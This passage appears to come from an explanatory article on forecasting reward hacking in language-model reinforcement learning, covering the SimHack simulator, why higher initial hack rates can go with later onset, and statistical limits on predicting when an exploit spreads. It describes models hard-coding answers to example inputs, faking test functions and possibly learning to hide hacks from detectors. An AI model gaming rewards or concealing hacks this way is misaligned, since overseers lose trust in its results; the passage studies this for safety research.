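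SimHack also ranks training problems by how strongly a hack on one spreads to the others. In the environment with instructions to write minimal code, the top-ranked problem was about colouring a grid, and the sampled hack returned the known answers for the three example inputs and zero for everything else. Such hard-coding was at first much rarer than wrong programs that happened to fit the examples, but it eventually dominated. Removing the top-ranked problems and repeating the training would test whether those problems start the spread.

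### Why a higher initial rate can go with a later onset

Deng and colleagues found that a higher initial rate can go with a later onset. This doesn't necessarily contradict the planted-keyword experiment, because the two studies varied different things.

Prime Intellect changed only the rewarded word and kept the model, the story prompt and the training settings the same. The words' initial rates varied by a factor of more than 500. Deng and colleagues compared different starting policies on the same loophole. Such policies can also differ in how often they solve the problems honestly, how reliably their hacks work and how easily a hack carries over between problems.

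The sum of waits shows how these differences can outweigh the initial rate. With 256 rollouts per step:

| Policy | Initial rate | Growth per hit | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 2% | about 100 steps |
| B | 0.1% | 10% | about 43 steps |

Policy A starts with twice as many hacks, but each one raises the policy's hack rate by much less. In the keyword experiment, growth per hit would have had to vary enormously to outweigh the difference between the rarest and most common words.

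The two studies also counted different things. A planted word always earned its bonus, whereas Deng and colleagues counted an attempt to fake the tests as a hack even if it failed. A policy that often writes a bad test function but rarely passes with it has a high initial hack rate, but GRPO has little to reinforce.

Similarly, in Prime Intellect's own experiments, changing only the visible task could double the time that "silver" took to spread. The initial rate therefore helps predict which of several exploits will spread first in one training setup, especially if their rates differ by a factor of ten or more, but it is a poor guide for comparing two models or two sets of problems.

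### Limits on any forecast

SimHack can predict only exploits that its users already know about and can detect. The detector for the run_tests() loophole needs a reference solution and a full set of real tests, which many environments lack. A developer who has such a detector could also penalise hacks directly, and Wong and colleagues kept hacking close to zero this way. Deng and colleagues prefer not to train against a detector because the model may learn to hide its hacks.

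The simulator also needs reference runs in the same environment with the same pool of problems, because it learns separate numbers for each problem. Deng and colleagues showed that these numbers can carry over from a 0.6-billion-parameter model to a 4-billion-parameter one. Both models are small by current standards, had their reasoning mode turned off, and come from the same family. If an exploit is too rare or difficult to appear in the reference runs, SimHack has no data to learn how it would spread in a larger model.

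Even a perfect forecast could give only a range of dates, because chance determines when each hit occurs. In the simple model where each hit raises the exploit's rate by a fraction g, the standard deviation of the total delay, as a share of its average, is

√(g/(g + 2))

| Effect of each hit on the exploit's rate | Standard deviation of the delay |
|---|---|
| Rises by 5% | 16% of the average |
| Rises by 20% | 30% |
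| Doubles | 58% |
| One hit is enough for takeoff | 100% |

Wong and colleagues' LeetCode runs fit the first row, with onsets between about 80 and 100 steps and an implied rise of 5 per cent per hit. The differences between sets of five runs in Deng and colleagues' data suggest a wider spread, perhaps 40 per cent or more, so chance must also affect the runs in ways this model leaves out.

If an exploit is so rare that most runs never sample it, and its rate stays constant, the best possible forecast is that it has a small chance of appearing during the run and, if it does, is equally likely to first appear at any step.
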